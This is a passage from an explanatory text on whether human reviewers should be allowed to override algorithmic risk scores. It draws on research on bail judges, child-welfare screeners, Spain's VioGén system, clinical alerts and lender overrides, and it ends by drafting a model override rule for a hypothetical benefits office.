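Checking how overridden cases turned out is hard because an organisation often sees the outcome of only one of the two possible decisions. Suppose a bail judge sees 100 defendants and releases 70, of whom 7 miss a court date or commit a crime. Her misconduct rate is 10%. The tool would also have released 70, including 50 of the people she released, and 4 of those 50 were among the 7 who committed misconduct. She jailed the other 20 people the tool would have released, so nobody can know how they would have behaved. The tool's misconduct rate would have been 4 in 70, about 6%, if all 20 had behaved well, and 24 in 70, about 34%, if none had. Her overrides made things worse in the first case and prevented a lot of harm in the second.

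Economists call this the selective labels problem. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points to similar gaps in medicine, where doctors who withhold life-sustaining treatment do not learn whether the patient would have survived with it. Irene's city has a similar problem, because it rarely finds out whether a claim it paid without investigation was honest.

A judge's reasons for overriding complicate the comparison further. She may think the tool has ranked the defendants wrongly, or she may accept its ranking but want to release more or fewer people than its threshold allows. Only a disagreement about the ranking tests whether she predicts misconduct better than the tool. Defendants released by a lenient judge could have a higher misconduct rate than those released by a strict one because the lenient judge releases riskier people, so a fair test has to compare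 each judge with the tool at the same release rate.

### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to do this with records from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Judges there received a report scoring each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommended detention for defendants who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16% of the total, and release for everyone else. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases. They detained 12% of the defendants recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention.

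The method relies on the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges almost at random, so judges working at similar times saw a similar mix of people. Some judges released nearly all the defendants below a certain score, so few outcomes are missing for those judges. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate in this group against the misconduct rate among the people released. They drew a line through the points and read off its value at a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had been released. They repeated this for a range of scores to estimate the misconduct rate that the tool alone would have produced at each release rate. Each judge can then be compared with the tool at her own release rate. A judge who follows the tool's ranking but prefers to release more people has the same misconduct rate as the tool in this comparison.

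Without the random assignment, the records would have been almost useless for comparing the judges with the tool. The share of judges doing worse than the tool could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumed about the jailed defendants.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants, though the margin of error is wide (a standard error of 14 points). The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new arrests for violent crimes. A more sophisticated machine-learning tool would have done better than 95% of the judges.

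Experienced judges could do worse than chance in this city because the tool itself was only a little better than chance. The estimated misconduct rate was 14.7% for all defendants, which is the rate expected from releasing people at random, and 13.8% for those the tool recommended releasing. With a gap of less than one point, a judge who is slightly worse than the tool can easily be worse than chance too.

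The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or faced a new arrest. The expected rate if the city had released everyone was lower, at 14.7%, but it would have applied to more people. Nearly 15 of every 100 defendants would have missed court or faced a new arrest, compared with about 13 under the judges' decisions. The city was jailing 17 of every 100 defendants to prevent fewer than two from doing so.

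### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and both groups did so for defendants who looked similar on the tool's measures. A judge's experience, sex, race and party made no detectable difference to the chance of being in the better group. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it.

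The two groups differed in how they used information that the tool ignored. Weaker judges were more reluctant than better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though both facts predicted misconduct only weakly. They were more willing to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or had an aggravating factor noted in the report, though these facts did predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, by about 10 percentage points. The better judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drugs and alcohol. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the weaker ones reported giving more weight to race, and the better ones to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford.

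Weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of someone accused of committing a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate barely changed after such cases. Across all the judges, the extra detentions fell mainly on people whom the tool recommended releasing, and on defendants who were not white.

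These contrasts are less precise than the 90% figure suggests. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to pick out the best tenth, so the "better" group contains everyone whose probability of doing worse than the tool was below 90%. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, describes the evidence on how these judges used information as suggestive, because there were only 62 of them. However, the differences do not seem to be luck, since estimates from the first half of a judge's cases correlated at 0.64 with those from the second half.

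The setting was also unfavourable for human judgment. Judges generally decided from the report, before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there and the defence said little, so judges had little to add to the tool's information. The law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, which is exactly what the tool predicted, so they had no other legitimate goal that might have justified an override.

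### The Allegheny glitch

Hotline staff in Allegheny County had more information. They knew what the caller had alleged, which the first version of the county's screening tool did not use, and they could search the family's records themselves. An accident then showed how they responded when the tool was wrong.

After the tool's launch in August 2016, some database queries returned zeros for facts that should have counted towards the score, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. Most of the resulting errors were small, but some families had scores that were much too low, and a few had scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that staff should have seen up to December 2017, and compared both sets with what staff had decided. These are the approximate results for families whose displayed score was between 11 and 15:

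| Displayed score | Investigated | Received services after an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

If staff had followed the displayed scores, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate. Instead, their decisions tracked the correct scores more closely. The services column suggests the extra investigations were worthwhile. At the top of the scale, where not investigating required a supervisor's approval, staff investigated 66% of the families with the "mandatory" label but 57% of those who had it by mistake.

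Staff may not have noticed any of the tool's errors. A screener who hears a worrying allegation and finds several earlier cases in the file will probably investigate whatever the score is. The correct score summarises much of the same history, so her decisions would match it better than the faulty one even if she never looked at either. But staff did not ignore the tool altogether. Among families who qualified for the mandatory label on their correct scores, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the tool's launch to 71% afterwards.

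In a fuller 2022 version of the study, De-Arteaga and colleagues could partly predict the errors from other facts about the family, so the errors were not random either. Families whose scores were too low may have been in more danger than other families with the same correct score, and something in the call may have alerted staff to it. This would explain why staff investigated them even more often than families whose scores were right. The 2022 version also has a hint that staff sometimes deferred too much to the algorithm. They seem to have investigated families with a mistaken mandatory label more often than similar families without one, and those investigations less often led to services or a reopened case. But only 41 families had a mistaken label, which is too few to be sure.

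The glitch is therefore good evidence that reviewers can avoid repeating a tool's errors when they can see the underlying facts themselves, but weaker evidence that they can recognise a wrong score. Many of these screeners had learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. The screen showed no breakdown of the score. A breakdown might have revealed the zeros, or it might have persuaded staff that they didn't need to open the records.

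### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together*, by the economists Grimon and Mills, reports a randomized trial of a risk score for child welfare staff. It covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning and had to agree unanimously on which reported families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care, and they did so in at least 73% of those cases. The tool made no recommendation, and staff could weigh the score as they liked.

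Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose teams could see the score, from about 17 to about 13 per 100 children. That fall narrowly misses statistical significance, but the fall in a combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment is significant. Teams with the score chose better among families with similar scores. They did not investigate more families or shift their investigations towards families with high scores. The children they decided not to visit came to less harm afterwards than those whom teams without the score decided not to visit.

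A likely reason is that the tool and the teams used different information. The score summarised the family's history but left out the current allegation, which staff had just heard. According to their meeting notes, teams with the score talked more about who lived in the household and what had changed recently. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score meant teams did not have to search through old records and could pay more attention to the new report. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

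Grimon and Mills also examined whether stricter rules would have worked better. State law ruled out a group in which the tool decided alone, so they simulated one that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the tool, its results were no better than those of teams who used the score freely. It would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families. They then considered making investigation compulsory at the top score of 20. Among children with this score whom teams did not investigate, later harm was 0.6 standard deviations above the mean when teams lacked the tool and 0.1 when they had it. A compulsory rule might therefore have helped before the tool arrived, but would have added little once staff could see the score.

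The trial compared having a score with not having one. The case for letting staff override the score rests on the simulations, which are less certain.

### Caseworkers, hiring managers and merchants

Swedish employment caseworkers look more like the bail judges. The Swedish Public Employment Service uses a tool that predicts how likely each jobseeker is to find work. It recommends a support programme for people with poor prospects and independent job search for the rest. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) applies Angelova and colleagues' method to data from 2022, which is possible because the booking system assigns jobseekers to caseworkers almost at random. If caseworkers target support at those who need it most, the people left to search alone should be those most likely to find a job. The employment rate among people left to search alone was 1.3 percentage points lower than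 it would have been if caseworkers had followed the tool. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the tool on this measure.

Caseworkers had to record why they departed from a recommendation for a particular programme. Some wrote that the person had a high chance of finding work anyway, and on average these jobseekers found work more often than a random selection would have. Rambjer infers that bad predictions cannot explain the whole loss and that caseworkers were also pursuing other aims. They may have been trying to offset a bias in the tool, which recommended programmes for immigrants more often than their prospects justified. Caseworkers sent more Swedish natives to programmes instead. Employment among natives then fell, and employment among immigrants did not change.

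Caseworkers could also legitimately aim to support those who would benefit most, who are not always those with the worst prospects. They do not seem to have achieved this either, since Rambjer found that their departures from the tool also lowered overall employment. Caseworkers who paid less attention to need did have higher employment rates among their programme participants. But they put more employable people into programmes, which would raise the rate even if the programmes had no effect.

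Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) compared how often hiring managers overrode an algorithm's recommendations with how their recruits turned out. According to Angelova and colleagues, managers with high override rates made worse hires. Because the comparison is between managers, it cannot show that any particular override was a mistake, and even a manager with a poor record may have made some excellent decisions to override.

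Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) came closer to testing an override rule directly. In a field experiment in the automotive industry, they studied how letting merchants override a data-driven tool affected profits, and concluded that organisations should reconsider the value of letting them do so. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the effect may differ between types of case, so the experiment does not justify banning all overrides.

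Some corrections depend on where reviewers think a recommendation came from, rather than on what they know. In an experiment published in *PNAS Nexus*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos gave education experts the same student work and the same recommended grades, but told some that the recommendations came from an AI and others that they came from a person. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) reports that the gap in grading fairness was 22% larger among experts who thought they were supervising an AI. Since the work and the recommendations were identical, only the label can explain the difference. An organisation can therefore change how its staff correct a recommendation by telling them where it came from, though the 22% figure does not measure which group graded more accurately.

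### The argument for restricting overrides

Taken together, the results for judges, caseworkers and hiring managers support an argument for limiting overrides:

1. An organisation should allow overrides only if they improve its decisions.
2. They improve decisions only if reviewers are right more often than the tool when the two disagree.
3. Most reviewers are right less often.
4. The organisation cannot tell in advance which overrides, or which reviewers, will be the exceptions.
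5. It should therefore restrict overrides or forbid them.

The second premise holds only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In Irene's city, where a wrong suspension does three times the harm of a wrong payment, overrides that pay a flagged claim are worth allowing if more than one in four is right, while for overrides that suspend a claim the tool would have paid, more than three in four must be right. A rule that applies the same standard to both will be too strict about payments or too lax about suspensions.

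The evidence for the third premise is strong in some settings. Besides laboratory experiments, Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often override recommendations to release, which raises detention rates. The two child-protection studies suggest the opposite. In both, staff knew the current allegation, which was not an input to the tool, whereas the bail judges relied mostly on the same information as the tool. This is probably the main reason for the difference, though the settings differ in other ways and no study has varied only what reviewers know.

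Following the tool more closely does not guarantee better results. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before competitive elections, bail judges became much more likely to detain high-risk defendants whom the tool recommended detaining, but misconduct rates changed little.

### Goals and facts outside the tool

One objection is that a tool predicts a single outcome, while the decision may serve several purposes. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) points out that accuracy may not be the most important goal of a judicial system. So an override that looks like an error by the tool's measure could be a good decision by another. According to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, for example, shop managers can improve on a stock-ordering tool by considering the cost of handling goods in the store, which the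 tool leaves out.

The objection is weak against the bail study, because the law gave those judges one goal and the tool predicted it. It is stronger in Allegheny County, where the score did not measure whether a call justified an investigation. But having a second goal doesn't mean reviewers achieve it. The Swedish caseworkers apparently had other aims, and employment still fell. An organisation that defends overrides on this ground should name the other goal and measure whether overrides serve it.

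A tool also cannot take account of facts that nobody has recorded. No one designing a benefits tool, for example, would include a field for letters from the fire service. Recorded facts can be wrong too, as they were during the Allegheny glitch, and a tool cannot check them independently.

Yet extra facts can make decisions worse. Angelova and colleagues built one model that imitated the better judges and another that imitated the weaker ones, using only the information available to the tool. The two models performed almost identically. The better judges outperformed their model, so whatever else they knew was helping them. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, and would have made better decisions by applying their usual habits to the tool's information and ignoring everything else in the report. To justify an override, extra information therefore has to bear on the decision, as the fire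 service's letter does and a missing telephone number mostly does not.

If the same useful fact keeps turning up, the organisation can add it to the tool. Angelova and colleagues suggest doing this with the facts that the better judges relied on. This approach would not work for rare events such as a fire, where a person is hardest to replace.

### Judgment of the individual case

Someone might accept that overrides reduce accuracy and still want to keep them. On this view, a person facing a serious decision is entitled to have somebody consider her own circumstances, and a prediction based on other people's records does not do that. If the city stopped Irene's benefit without letting anyone read her letter, she would have a complaint even if its tool were right 99 times in 100.

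This is a moral claim, so error rates cannot refute it. It gives Irene a right to a hearing, but it does not entitle Paul to act on a hunch about her or justify a judge in detaining a defendant because of someone else's crime. Individual judgment also varies between officials. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research in Virginia, where judges differed widely in whether and how they followed a risk tool. A defendant who stays in jail because of which judge heard his case has a complaint about unequal treatment that is as serious as Irene's.

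An organisation could respect the claim without letting every reviewer override the tool at will. It could limit overrides to cases where the person has raised something the tool did not account for, or give the power to an appeals officer. The second option is adequate only if Irene can reach the officer before the money stops.

### Skilled reviewers behind a poor average

The fourth premise is the weakest part of the argument because the averages include people whose overrides help. A complete ban on overrides would also stop the 10% of judges and 20% of caseworkers who did better than the tool.

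The bail figures give a rough idea of how much difference this would make. Compared with the tool, the weaker group of judges raised misconduct by 3.5 percentage points and the better group lowered it by 1.5. The overall increase was 2.4 points, which implies that the better group handled about 22% of the cases. If only that group could override, and everyone else followed the tool's ranking, misconduct would be about 0.3 points lower than with the tool alone and 2.7 points lower than with free overrides. Ending all overrides would therefore achieve most of the improvement, and letting the better judges keep theirs would add only a little.

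Even that small gain depends on the court identifying the right people. Angelova and colleagues could not rank individual judges reliably, even with about 600 cases per judge on average. A benefits office that rarely learns the truth about its cases would find this harder. Skill exists and persists, so the premise is wrong, but this difficulty makes it close to right in practice for many organisations.

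### Four possible rules

| Rule | Most suitable when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | Reviewers know relevant facts that the tool lacks | Habit, prejudice and recent events influence decisions |
| Override for listed reasons | The organisation can name the facts that should change a decision | The list omits something important, or staff pick whichever reason fits |
| Override by selected staff | There are many cases with known outcomes | The organisation selects the wrong people |
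| No override | The tool predicts exactly what the decision is about, and reviewers know nothing more | Nobody corrects faulty data |

The Colorado study offers the best support for allowing free overrides, but there a team had to agree on the decision, and the tool gave a score without recommending what to do. Grimon and Mills found some signs that larger teams used the score more fairly, though team size was not randomly assigned. An organisation that lets one hurried employee overrule a recommendation should not expect the same results.

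None of these studies compared a list of reasons with free overrides. The closest evidence is Rambjer's finding that caseworkers who cited good job prospects made better-than-random choices, which does not show that they chose better than the tool. A list also helps by directing attention to facts a colleague can check, such as "the claimant has documents that explain the change of address," rather than to impressions such as "the claimant seems honest."

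Limiting overrides to selected staff would suit an organisation that processes tens of thousands of similar cases and finds out how they turn out. It should choose those staff by their results rather than their background. Bail judges who had been police officers did worse on average, but excluding them all would also rule out some good ones, and the finding comes from a single court.

On accuracy alone, the bail court is the best candidate for a ban on overrides. Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the tool at the existing release rates would prevent about 300 incidents of misconduct a year. Allegheny County's experience is a reason not to ban overrides elsewhere. If staff there had been unable to override the scores, zeros from a faulty database would have determined which families received a visit.

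Irene's city can apply different rules to different decisions. It can let any reviewer pay a flagged claim based on a document or another fact that a colleague could check, because such overrides are worthwhile even if most turn out to be wrong. The city should demand much more from a reviewer who wants to suspend a claim that the tool would pay. It could require a second person to agree, or allow the reviewer only to open an investigation while the payments continue.

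## Writing the override rule

Irene's city now lets any reviewer override the tool and pay a flagged claim because of a fact that a colleague could check, but it requires much stronger support for suspending a claim that the tool would pay. This policy is too loose for Paul to work from, because it leaves open whether he can act alone, what he has to write down, and whether Irene's money stops while he waits for an answer. A written override rule settles seven such points, and each involves a trade-off.

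| Clause | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Who may override | Claimants, from staff who don't know the file | Delay when the right person is away |
| In which direction | People exposed to the worse mistake | Opposite mistakes stand |
| On what grounds | Equal treatment of similar cases | Good reasons that nobody foresaw |
| With what record | Later checks, and repairs to the tool | The reviewer's time |
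| With whose approval | The office, from careless or corrupt overrides | A second person's time, and a wait |
| By what deadline | Claimants, from an endless review | Some rushed decisions |
| What happens meanwhile | Claimants, from harm that nobody can undo | Some payments on false claims |

The first clause should name the role that can override the algorithm and a substitute, because if the power belongs to one employee, nobody can use it when that employee is ill. The role can be one close to the case or a more senior one. Allegheny County involved its supervisors, which makes decisions more consistent but relies on someone who may not have heard the caller. Paul has read the fire service's letter and his team leader hasn't, which is a reason to give Paul the power.

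### Which direction: Spain's VioGén

Spain's police use a system called VioGén to estimate how much danger a woman faces from a violent partner or former partner. They have made more than 7.1 million assessments with it since 2007. The current rules are in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), which took effect on 30 June 2025.

Officers investigating a complaint fill in a form of risk indicators, checking the answers where they can with the woman, the accused man, witnesses and documents. The system then assigns a risk level of low, medium, high or extreme, and each level brings compulsory protection measures. Officers may raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form doesn't capture, but the rule doesn't let them lower it. According to Martinez, Garcia and colleagues, the previous version worked the same way and used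 classical statistics rather than artificial intelligence.

A one-way rule makes sense when one mistake is far worse than the other. If, for example, wrongly lowering a level does nine times the harm of wrongly keeping it, an officer should lower it only when more than 90% sure that the woman doesn't need the extra protection. Few officers could honestly be that sure within days of a complaint, so a ban on lowering would mostly block bad decisions.

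Levels that are too high still use up police time that another woman may need. The Ministerio del Interior requires an officer who cannot arrange all the compulsory measures to tell whoever controls the staff and equipment, and to record the problem in the system. This reveals the shortage but doesn't provide more officers.

A risk level can come down only through a new assessment. At medium, high and extreme risk, officers first reassess after the court has ruled on protection, and no more than 15 days after the initial assessment. If there are no further incidents, they then reassess within 72 hours for extreme risk, seven days for high risk and 30 days for medium risk. At low risk they have 60 days if court measures are in force and 90 if not. An initial overestimate of extreme risk can therefore last up to 15 days before a new assessment is due, and a later one up to 72 hours.

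An officer who thinks a level is too high could also lower it by changing an answer on the form, much as the clerk in Irene's city could relabel her temporary address. Officers may redo the first assessment as often as necessary, for up to 72 hours, before they send their report to the court, and only the last version goes into the report. This is meant to let them replace "don't know" answers with better information. Later assessments go to the judge and prosecutor only if the level has risen, so a questionable reduction is less likely to attract outside attention than an increase. An auditor should compare successive versions of the form and look for answers that changed without new evidence.

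Police reportedly left the automatic level unchanged in about 95% of cases under the earlier version. Under a one-way rule, which lets officers raise a level but not lower it, such a figure overstates how often they agree with the tool. If officers raise five levels in 100 and think another ten are too high, the recorded acceptance rate is 95%, but they agree with only 85% of the levels.

### Grounds and reasons

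An override rule can also favour one outcome by requiring more paperwork for the other. The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which applies rules to immigration records and recommends which action staff should consider next. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that the tool was meant to save staff from searching for the next suitable action or record. The campaign group Privacy International reported in 2024 that officials have to explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but can accept one without explanation. According to the ICO, the Home Office says it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones.

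Encouragement doesn't remove the difference in effort. The override-cost model from earlier can show its size if following the tool also takes some effort. Let co be the effort of overriding and cf the effort of following. The reviewer then overrides when:

q > (Bo + co − cf) / (Bf + Bo)

In the earlier example with equal blame, only overriding took effort, and Paul's bar was 60%. If both choices require the same explanation, co and cf cancel out and the bar falls to 50%, however long the explanation is. An organisation can therefore ask for reasons without favouring the tool, as long as it asks both those who follow the tool and those who override it.

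Asking Paul to explain his decision whether he overrides the flag or follows it also produces a better record. If he explains only his overrides, the city learns why he paid some claimants but not why he suspended the others. An auditor who later finds that Irene's suspension was a mistake couldn't tell whether Paul had read the letter and rejected it or had never opened it. But at three minutes per explanation, 500 flagged claims take up 1,500 minutes a month, enough time for about 33 proper reviews.

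A rule can deliberately require a reason for one choice and not the other. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* describes an alert that appeared when a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a respiratory infection that antibiotics don't help. The alert asked the clinician to type a justification for keeping the order, but cancelling it required no explanation. The justification went into the patient's record, where colleagues could see it. If the clinician typed nothing, the record showed that no justification had been given.

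The results were modest. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports that a pilot found no significant effect, while a follow-up with more statistical power found that inappropriate prescribing fell by 7 percentage points. ECRI's *Stopping Behavioral Interventions May Cause Rebound in Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) reports that inappropriate prescribing rose again once the prompts stopped. The extra work was justified because the guideline was usually right and the clinician's habit usually wrong. An organisation that doesn't know which is more reliable can't justify the work this way. These trials can't show whether asking for a written reason both for following the guideline and for overriding it leads to better decisions, since clinicians who followed it wrote nothing.

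### When the reasons mean nothing

A compulsory reason can also become a formality. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.4 million prescribing alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh. Doctors overrode 95.2% of them. They had to choose a reason from a menu each time, and these were the most common choices:

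| Menu choice | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| Physician approved override | 43.4% |
| No overridden reason selected | 37.7% |
| Physician reviewed drug interaction | 7.8% |
| Physician clinical judgement | 5.5% |

The first choice only repeats that a doctor overrode the alert, and the second makes the requirement optional. Doctors typed an explanation for fewer than one override in 200, and 68% of these entries were meaningless, such as a single letter or "Gjgfh".

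Most of the overrides may still have been right. Two clinical pharmacists reviewed a sample of 307 and judged 79% appropriate. That figure is not an estimate for the hospitals as a whole, because the sample took similar numbers from most types of alert, while duplicate-drug alerts made up about 80% of all alerts. The differences between types are more useful, with the pharmacists approving 86% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts but only 43% of overrides of alerts about a new drug allergy. The hospitals could have learned more by checking a few dozen files of each type than by reading 4.2 million menu choices.

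American evidence points the same way. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs*, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care to be inappropriate. The most common recorded reason (44%) was that the clinician would monitor the patient as recommended. An auditor can at least check whether that monitoring took place. A review for the US government's patient-safety programme, *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, likewise concludes that whether overrides are appropriate depends largely on the type of alert.

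Unlike a menu, free text lets staff report problems nobody anticipated. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* found that comments revealed alerts appearing at the wrong moment or to the wrong person. Irene's city could learn from such comments that its tool treats a fire as suspicious, but only if an analyst reads them.

### Approval and blocking

TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* covers a Yale University review of 32 articles on alerts in clinical software. The review distinguishes *soft stops*, which let the user continue after giving a reason, from *hard stops*, which block an action entirely or allow it only if a third party agrees. By this definition, a compulsory second signature is a hard stop.

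In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a nearly absolute block on prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The combination makes bleeding much more likely. They assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia medical centres either to a new alert or to the usual procedure, which involved a pharmacist. According to Penn Medicine, the alert blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

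The block made clinicians less likely to reorder the drug. They did not reorder it within ten minutes after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) under the usual procedure. But the university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the block group had waited for treatment they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None of the four was harmed.

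If clinicians facing the block had behaved like the comparison group, they would have given up about 26 of the 194 orders. The block therefore changed roughly 85 more decisions, with one known delay for every 21 of them. It is unclear whether the benefit outweighed the delays, because a count of reordered drugs doesn't measure how many patients avoided bleeding. The ethics board had at first rejected the study because the block seemed so certain to work that withholding it from the comparison group would be unfair.

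Even a rule against a dangerous drug combination can have legitimate exceptions. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year at the hospitals still received both drugs after the trial, sometimes for good reasons such as HIV treatment. By then, a pharmacist called when a clinician ordered both. The call also interrupts the clinician, but the pharmacist can hear the explanation and help decide.

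Later research supports blocking, with similar reservations. Four studies in the Yale review compared the two kinds of stop. Three found hard stops more effective, but none of the four compared how often each kind led to harm. Three of the ten studies that examined users' experience found that staff disliked hard stops and worked around them. In one, clinicians avoided a template that contained a hard stop. In another, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to keep the alert from appearing, which can damage the records the tool relies on.

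Hard stops are most suitable when exceptions are rare and can wait. Neither condition holds for claims like Irene's. If four in ten flagged claims are honest, releases will be routine. A delay of a few days can also leave someone unable to pay the rent.

### Deadlines and the time in between

The danger to the Philadelphia patients came from the wait, not from a wrong decision or a missing right to override. An override rule can easily allow such a wait if it sets a deadline for the reviewer but none for the person who has to approve.

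The deadline should depend on how much harm waiting does. After the first reassessment, VioGén's timetable requires the most frequent checks for women in the greatest danger. Protective measures for the assigned level start at once, and a later assessment adjusts them. The equivalent in Irene's city is to keep paying until somebody has decided to stop. A shorter deadline would limit the cost of paying false claims, but it would also give claimants less time to find a letter and reviewers less time to check it. An office that often misses its deadline should look at its threshold and staffing before giving reviewers even less time.

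### How lenders handle overrides

Banks have long overridden scores in both directions. Approving an applicant below the cut-off is a *low-side override*, and refusing one above it is a *high-side override*. Lenders distinguish between them because they carry different risks and produce different evidence.

Suppose a bank normally lends to people who score at least 620. An applicant with a score of 610 missed payments while she was ill but has since paid everything on time. A loan officer could approve the loan and choose a *reason code*, a short label such as "documented temporary hardship" that lets the bank group similar decisions. An approval limit might allow the officer to do this for loans up to $10,000 and scores down to 600, and require a senior colleague to sign off on anything beyond that. This keeps small exceptions quick and saves the extra review for those that could cost the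 bank the most.

The bank can later judge its low-side overrides by comparing the borrowers' default rate with the rate the score predicted for them. If the score predicted that 12% would default and 8% did, the officers picked out better risks than the tool could, even if only 5% of borrowers above the cut-off defaulted. Whether the loans were worth making is a separate question, which depends on the price of the loan and the losses.

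A bank can't test its high-side overrides against outcomes, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It therefore needs to examine the reasons for these overrides more closely when it makes the decision. Under the official commentary to Regulation B, the American rule against credit discrimination, a lender that refuses someone who passed the scoring stage must give reasons that come from the judgment that led to the refusal, not from the score.

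Discretion in either direction can also hide discrimination. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, published by American supervisors in 2009, list as warning signs unclear guidance on overriding credit scores, poor records of the reasons for overrides, and a relatively high share of overrides. A bank might help some applicants document a hardship and refuse others with the same score. Each approval would look reasonable on its own, so the bank has to compare the applicants who received exceptions with those who nearly did.

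A benefits office can copy most of this. It can track releases and suspensions separately, require extra approval only for unusually large sums, and compare claimants who had similar flags but different outcomes.

### A model rule

Irene's city could adopt the following rule for claims that its tool has flagged:

1. The reviewer assigned to a claim may release payment. If that reviewer is away for more than one working day, the duty reviewer may do so.
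2. A reviewer may not suspend a claim that the tool has not flagged, but may open an investigation while payment continues.
3. The reviewer may release payment because of any document or fact that a colleague could check and that explains the flag or shows it to be wrong.
4. Whether releasing or suspending, the reviewer writes one sentence naming the fact that decided the case.
5. A release needs no approval. A suspension takes effect when a second reviewer has read the file and agreed.
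6. The reviewer decides within ten working days. An undecided claim then goes to the duty reviewer, who has five more.
7. Payment continues until a suspension takes effect.

The first clause gives Paul the power because of his assignment, so he doesn't have to ask permission to use it. The duty reviewer will know less about the file, but having one avoids a gap.

Clause 2 lets reviewers correct the tool in only one direction. This protects claimants from a reviewer's hunch, but it may let a false claim run longer when the hunch is right. Unlike VioGén's rule, the clause still lets the reviewer act on the hunch by investigating.

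The third clause avoids a closed list of grounds for an override, since nobody drafting one would have thought of a fire. It instead requires a fact that someone else can check, which excludes "she seems honest". This requirement will disadvantage truthful claimants who have no documents, so "fact" should include something the reviewer can confirm by phone.

One sentence is enough for clause 4 because the evidence is already in the file. An auditor who reads "Fire service letter of 3 March explains both moves" knows what to check, and the analysts can see what the tool missed. The same requirement applies to suspensions, so neither choice is easier.

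Clause 5 requires a second signature for the more harmful decision, suspending a claim, and this adds work. If the team suspends 300 of 500 flagged claims a month and each second reading takes 15 minutes, the readings take 4,500 minutes. The explanations take another 1,500. The team has 30,000 minutes a month and needs 22,500 to review 500 claims properly, so it has time for both. At a threshold of 60, which flags 1,000 claims, it wouldn't. To guard against careless or corrupt releases, the team leader can read a random sample of released claims after they are paid.

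Clauses 6 and 7 replace the timer that would have suspended Irene's benefit. The city now bears the cost of delay, and can lose fifteen working days of payments on a false claim. If the duty reviewer misses the second deadline too, the claim should appear on a list that the head of benefits has to clear.

### The same power, made unusable

The city could keep the first sentence of that rule unchanged and still make it nearly worthless. For example, a cautious manager could require a four-page form and the team leader's signature for every release, leave suspensions free of paperwork, and restore the ten-day timer.

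Each addition sounds reasonable. Paul has to fill in a form with the claimant's history, the reviewer's assessment of each risk factor and an explanation of why the tool was wrong. He can't know why it was wrong because nobody has told him how it works. The form takes him 25 minutes. The team leader has 600 minutes a month for signatures and needs 15 for each, so she can approve 40 releases a month.

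Of the 500 flagged claims, 200 are honest, and the team recognises 150 of these. Under the model rule, it would release all 150, for a catch rate of 75%. If a signature were also required, it would release only 40 before the timer ran out, and the catch rate would fall to 20%. The other 110 claimants would lose their money even though a reviewer had read their files and concluded they should be paid.

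Reviewers would soon change their behaviour too. If the form is more trouble to Paul than the blame for following a wrong flag, he has no reason to override the flag even when he is certain it is wrong. He would learn to stop looking for letters he can't act on. The team leader might then receive so few requests that she has time to sign them all, and the records would show that the office had approved every override its reviewers requested.

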